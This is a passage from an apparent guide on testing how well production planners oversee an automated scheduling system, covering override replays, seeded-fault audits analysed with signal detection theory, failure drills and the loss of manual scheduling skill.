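Seeded faults measure whether planners notice errors. To find out whether planners' real overrides helped, the plant can simulate the same shift twice, once with the schedule the system proposed and once with the schedule the planner released. Each simulation starts from the stored data, then adds the breakdowns, actual processing times and rush orders that came later. In a plant that re-solves every five minutes, the system would soon have changed the rejected schedule too, so both simulations have to keep re-solving.

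The result depends on what the plant uses to score the schedules. Take the earlier phone call, in which A2's customer accepted delivery by hour 13 and the planner switched to A1-B1-B2-A2:

| A2's due date in the replay | Proposed schedule | Planner's schedule | Apparent effect of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| hour 9, from the database | 6 | 8 | costs 2 |
| hour 13, from the customer | 6 | 4 | saves 2 |

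A simulator that shares the scheduling system's data and constraints also shares its errors, so it will tend to rate overrides based on local knowledge as mistakes. The plant should take due dates, stock and machine conditions from delivery notes, warehouse counts and maintenance records wherever it can. It should also simulate schedules that were actually run and compare the simulated finish times with the real ones. If the simulator is typically wrong by two hours, it can't show whether moving an order by one hour helped.

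A single replay is weak evidence, because a chance event such as a breakdown at hour 5 may have made the decision look better or worse than it was. Repeating each replay with many plausible processing times and averaging over dozens of overrides reduces the effect of chance. Replays still cover only the changes that people made. To look for changes they may have missed, a second planner could review a random sample of approved schedules and note what she would have changed, and those changes could be simulated too.

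Research on production planners offers few ready-made tools for recording overrides or testing supervision. Rannertshauser, Antons and Arlinghaus (2024), in *Interactions between planners' and PPC systems*, report that no environment existed for testing methods to reduce planners' biases. As a first step, they derived simulation scenarios from the literature and from interviews with 12 experts, but this work does not yet provide a tested method.

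### Drills without the scheduling system

In a drill, planners schedule for a few hours as if the system had failed, using the last saved list, the open orders and whatever floor staff tell them by phone. The plant measures how long they take to produce a valid schedule, how many hard constraints they break, and how much more their schedule costs than the system's on the same data. The plant doesn't have to run the planners' schedule, but it can try it on one line after someone has checked it, while the other lines run as usual.

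People who know about a drill can prepare for it. They might print the order list the evening before, or a manager might pick a quiet day and bring in a second planner. Bainbridge notes that manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over without warning doesn't have that understanding. A briefing before the drill gives planners that understanding, which removes one of the hardest parts of a real failure. The plant can agree on a month with its planners and keep the day and hour secret.

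The length of the drill matters as well. The ICO suggests agreeing on a "stand in" time, during which an alternative process runs while developers repair the AI system. If the supplier needs six hours for a repair, a 40-minute drill tests only the easy part, when the saved list still matches conditions on the shop floor. A useful drill also includes a shift handover and the restart.

### An audit of 400 schedules

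Suppose the mediocre team's figures come from a test with seeded faults:

| | Changed | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded fault | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Sound | 38 | 342 | 380 |
| Total | 44 | 356 | 400 |

The reviewers changed 44 of 400 schedules, an override rate of 11%. They changed 6 of the 20 faulty schedules, a detection rate of 30%, and 38 of the 380 sound ones, a false-alarm rate of 10%. About 14% of their overrides (6 of 44) were warranted.

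Changing 44 schedules at random would have caught 2.2 faults on average (20 × 44/400), and six or more only about 1.5% of the time. So the reviewers can probably tell faulty schedules from sound ones, though not well.

With only 20 faults, the detection rate is very uncertain. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a share estimated from a small sample, runs from about 15% to 52%. The plant can't tell from this audit whether its reviewers miss half of all faults or five out of six. The interval also assumes the 20 results are independent, so if two planners did all the reviewing, the uncertainty about planners in general is larger.

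Three of the figures need further care:

- A reviewer may change a faulty schedule without having seen the fault. If she changes 10% of schedules for reasons unrelated to any planted error, she will change two of the 20 faulty ones by accident. Perhaps only four of the six were real detections, which is why the test should record what each change fixed.
- The "sound" schedules may contain real faults that nobody has found. Someone should look at the 38 false alarms before calling them mistakes.
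- The share of warranted overrides depends on how many faults the plant planted. If only one schedule in 100 is faulty in normal work and the reviewers behave in the same way, the share falls from 14% to about 3%.

### Separating judgement from caution

A team may miss many faults because it can't recognise them, or because it sees them but hesitates to intervene. Signal detection theory distinguishes these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who monitor AI systems for wrong or unfair outputs.

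Imagine that every schedule gives the planner some degree of suspicion, and that she changes it if the suspicion exceeds her threshold. Faulty schedules arouse more suspicion on average, but the two groups overlap. In the simplest version of the theory, suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups. As *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it, sensitivity, written d′, is then the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At d′ = 0 she can't distinguish the groups at all. The audit gives

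d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.10) = −0.52 − (−1.28) ≈ 0.76

where z turns a share into a position on the standard normal curve. If these reviewers saw one faulty and one sound schedule side by side, they would pick the faulty one about 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The small sample makes d′ uncertain too, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 1.4.

With a d′ of 0.76, this team could catch 80% of faults only by lowering their threshold for overriding so far that they also changed about 53% of sound schedules. They therefore need better information or better training rather than an instruction to be stricter.

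Suppose another team also catches 30% of faults but changes only 1% of sound schedules. Its d′ is about 1.8. These planners recognise faults much better but intervene too rarely. If they changed 10% of sound schedules, they would catch about 70% of the faults. More training would not address this, so the plant should instead look at whether deadlines and blame discourage them from intervening.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) similarly argues that the usual measures in research on AI assistance, accuracy and agreement with the AI, don't show whether a design has shifted people's threshold for accepting evidence. A plant that tests a new screen should therefore report detection and false alarms separately.

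The calculation assumes that reviewers' suspicion varies as much among faulty schedules as among sound ones, which one audit can't check. Suspicion probably varies more among faulty schedules, because some faults are obvious and others nearly invisible. Asking reviewers to rate their suspicion from 1 to 5, in addition to making a decision, would show whether the assumption holds.

### How many faults a plant needs

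To estimate a detection rate near 30% to within 10 percentage points, the plant needs about 80 seeded faults. If one schedule in 20 contains a fault, this requires 1,600 reviews, or about 267 hours at ten minutes each. Raising the share to one in four cuts this to 320 reviews and about 53 hours, but more frequent faults make reviewers more alert, so the test overstates their usual detection rate.

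Comparing detection rates before and after a change requires even more faults. Suppose the plant retrains its reviewers and hopes to raise detection from 30% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of seeing a statistically significant difference, it needs about 93 faults before the training and 93 after. For an improvement from 30% to 40%, it needs about 360 before and 360 after. Few plants can run that many tests, so they should test changes they expect to have a large effect, or pool results over a year or across sites.

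The same numbers are too small for ranking individual planners. If four people share the 20 faults, each sees five. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* advises combining data until the sample is large enough for statistical analysis. In covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through airport checkpoints. The results gave some support to assessing screeners with projected images when the images were challenging and each screener had seen about 100 of them. A planner who reviews one seeded schedule a week would need about two years to reach that number.

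### Acting on the results

Repeated overrides are the easiest to act on. If 15 of last month's 44 overrides lengthened the same changeover, the standard time is probably wrong, and correcting it will save the planners 15 edits a month. The people who override a schedule usually can't make that correction themselves. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and redesigns or retrains the system, and compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist overrides a wrong result and also reports the pattern to the people who can change the tool. A plant can do the same by giving every recurring reason for overrides an owner and a due date, then checking whether the overrides continue after the correction, which would mean the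 diagnosis was wrong.

The scheduling system could also learn from the edits automatically. Planners who keep choosing A1-B1-B2-A2 over A1-A2-B1-B2 behave as if B1's weight were above the threshold of 3. With enough such choices, the system could narrow down the weights planners seem to have in mind. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) tested a similar idea in forecasting, using a laboratory experiment and a field study. In its method, the algorithm trains on human judgement and repeatedly adjusts how much weight to give it. The forecasts were more accurate than those from four established methods, including letting people adjust the algorithm's forecast and combining human judgement with that forecast.

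A schedule is harder to learn from than a forecast, because actual demand later shows which forecast was closer, while the rejected schedule never runs. The system may then learn preferences that nobody wants it to follow. If the planner made the choice because of the lorry, a permanently higher weight on B1 is wrong from the next day on. If a supervisor avoids changeovers to protect his bonus, the system will learn to avoid them too. Approvals are the worst data to learn from, because if planners click "approve" without looking, the system will treat its own mistakes as their preferences.

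The plant can limit the damage by learning only from edits with the reason "changed priority", and only when several planners make the same choice and the replays support it. Someone should test each new weight on past shifts before approving it, and be able to restore the old one. The ICO asks for documented controls that keep reviewers' errors out of the system's future decisions, including a way to overturn the decisions of "one rogue human reviewer". Evidence from factories is scarce here too. Pereira and colleagues found that the manufacturing research they surveyed largely lacks designs in which workers give feedback on adaptive scheduling and similar decisions.

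An audit can also show that a plant should drop an approval step. Suppose one schedule in 100 is faulty and the mediocre team reviews 1,000. It catches three of the ten faulty schedules and needlessly changes 99 of the 990 sound ones. Leaving aside the planners' time, the review is worthwhile only if a fault costs more than 33 times as much as a needless change. If a needless change costs 2, as the lorry override would have without a lorry, a fault has to cost more than 66. For the careful team, the same calculation gives a threshold of 15. If faults cost less than the team's threshold, the plant is better off moving the decision from approval to veto or audit.

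The manufacturer should decide in advance when to require human approval again. The ICO recommends documenting an acceptable error rate and returning to manual review when automated decisions exceed it. For a production line, the trigger could be more than two faults in 100 audited changes, or any new product, new machine or major software update.

Training makes sense when reviewers miss a particular kind of fault. Suppose the six detections were five of eight false due dates, one of seven cases of missing material and none of five outdated processing times. The obvious next step is to show planners when each processing time was last measured and have them practise on outdated ones. The breakdown is only a hint, though, because a team that misses all five could still have a true detection rate of up to 43% for that kind of fault.

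### Losing the skill to take over

Every measure that reduces the need for overrides also gives operators less practice at making them. Bainbridge called this an irony of automation, because designers automate what is easy to automate and leave operators the rest, including taking over when something goes wrong. Operators then need more skill than usual but have less, because physical skills deteriorate without use and people recall knowledge less easily if they seldom need it. She applied the argument mainly to industrial process control but named scheduling among the mental skills that need practice.

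Bainbridge also worried about the next generation of operators. Those who monitored automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and she thought they were relying on skills that their successors could not be expected to have. A planner who joined after the scheduling system arrived may never have sequenced a full shift. She argued that classroom teaching won't close the gap, because people understand and remember little of it without practical exercises.

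Few studies have measured this loss of skill, and most cover only a few hours. In the first space-capsule experiment, Manzey and colleagues had the three groups with an aid work by hand before and after using it for two hours. People whose aid had only diagnosed faults or listed the necessary actions became considerably better with practice at keeping the oxygen level in range. Those whose aid had taken over this task completely, by also carrying out the actions, became slightly worse at it. None of the groups became worse at diagnosing faults.

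Judging by that result, planners who still diagnose problems would keep that skill, but those who never build a sequence would lose the ability to build one. Manzey and colleagues describe an older experiment that is closer to scheduling, in which Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people automated support for a planning task and then withdrew it. People then took longer to make decisions, most of all those whose system had proposed a decision and carried it out once they agreed. The 2025 air-traffic experiment described earlier is consistent with this finding.

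None of these studies shows how three years of approving schedules affects a planner's manual skills. Manzey and colleagues think the weak effects they found may understate the loss of skill in real workplaces, where it develops over months and years. Planners also differ from the students they tested, because some have skills built over years of manual scheduling and others have never scheduled manually.

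A plant can measure the loss directly by repeating its drills. It should use new cases of similar difficulty each time, as the space-capsule experiment did, or planners will improve just by remembering the answers. It should track time as well as cost. If a planner's hand-made schedules stay about 10% more expensive than the system's but now take her 40 minutes instead of 25, the line would stand idle for an extra 15 minutes in a real failure.

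Bainbridge suggests that operators maintain their skills by taking manual control for a short period in each shift, or by practising on a simulator if they can't. The cost can be small. If planners schedule one of eight lines by hand on one day in five, and those schedules cost 10% more, the plant's total scheduling cost rises by 10% × 1/8 × 1/5, or 0.25%. Planners should finish their own sequence before they see the system's, and then compare the two, because this skill develops only through use and feedback. Some of the practice should involve unfamiliar problems. Trainers can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommends teaching general strategies rather than fixed responses. She adds that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.
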